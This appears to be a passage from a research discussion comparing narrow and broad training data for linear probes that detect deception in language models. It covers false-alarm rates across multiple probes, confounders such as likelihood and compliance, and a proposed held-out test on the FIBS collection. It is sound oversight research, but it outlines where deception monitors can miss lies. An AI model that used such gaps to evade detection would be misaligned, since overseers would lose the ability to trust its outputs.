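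The 0.721 result also isn't a fair measure of what a single probe can do, because that probe was trained on one pair of instructions, chosen using 150 examples from three of the ten datasets. The study doesn't report a probe trained on all 16 kinds of deception together, which is what someone arguing for broad data would recommend.

Using separate probes also has practical drawbacks. An operator has to know which kinds of deception to expect, and each added probe can raise more false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of honest replies, together they would flag about 15%. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes give similar scores, but that similarity also reduces the benefit of having 16.

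Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on three topics of elementary facts, yet on Llama and Gemma 4 it outperformed a probe trained on 129,776 responses under shared persona prompts. This suggests that the breadth of the training data can matter less than which correlations the data break. The weakness of this approach is that someone had to identify likelihood and compliance as confounders first. Broad data might break correlations that nobody has thought of, but only if those correlations are absent from some of the datasets.

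The two positions lead to different predictions about a kind of lie missing from the training data. To test these predictions on the FIBS collection, researchers could hold out one family at a time, train a broad probe on the other 27, and compare it on the held-out family with narrow probes chosen without that family's labels. Each family would need honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts. Otherwise, one probe might score higher only because it is better at detecting differences between prompts.
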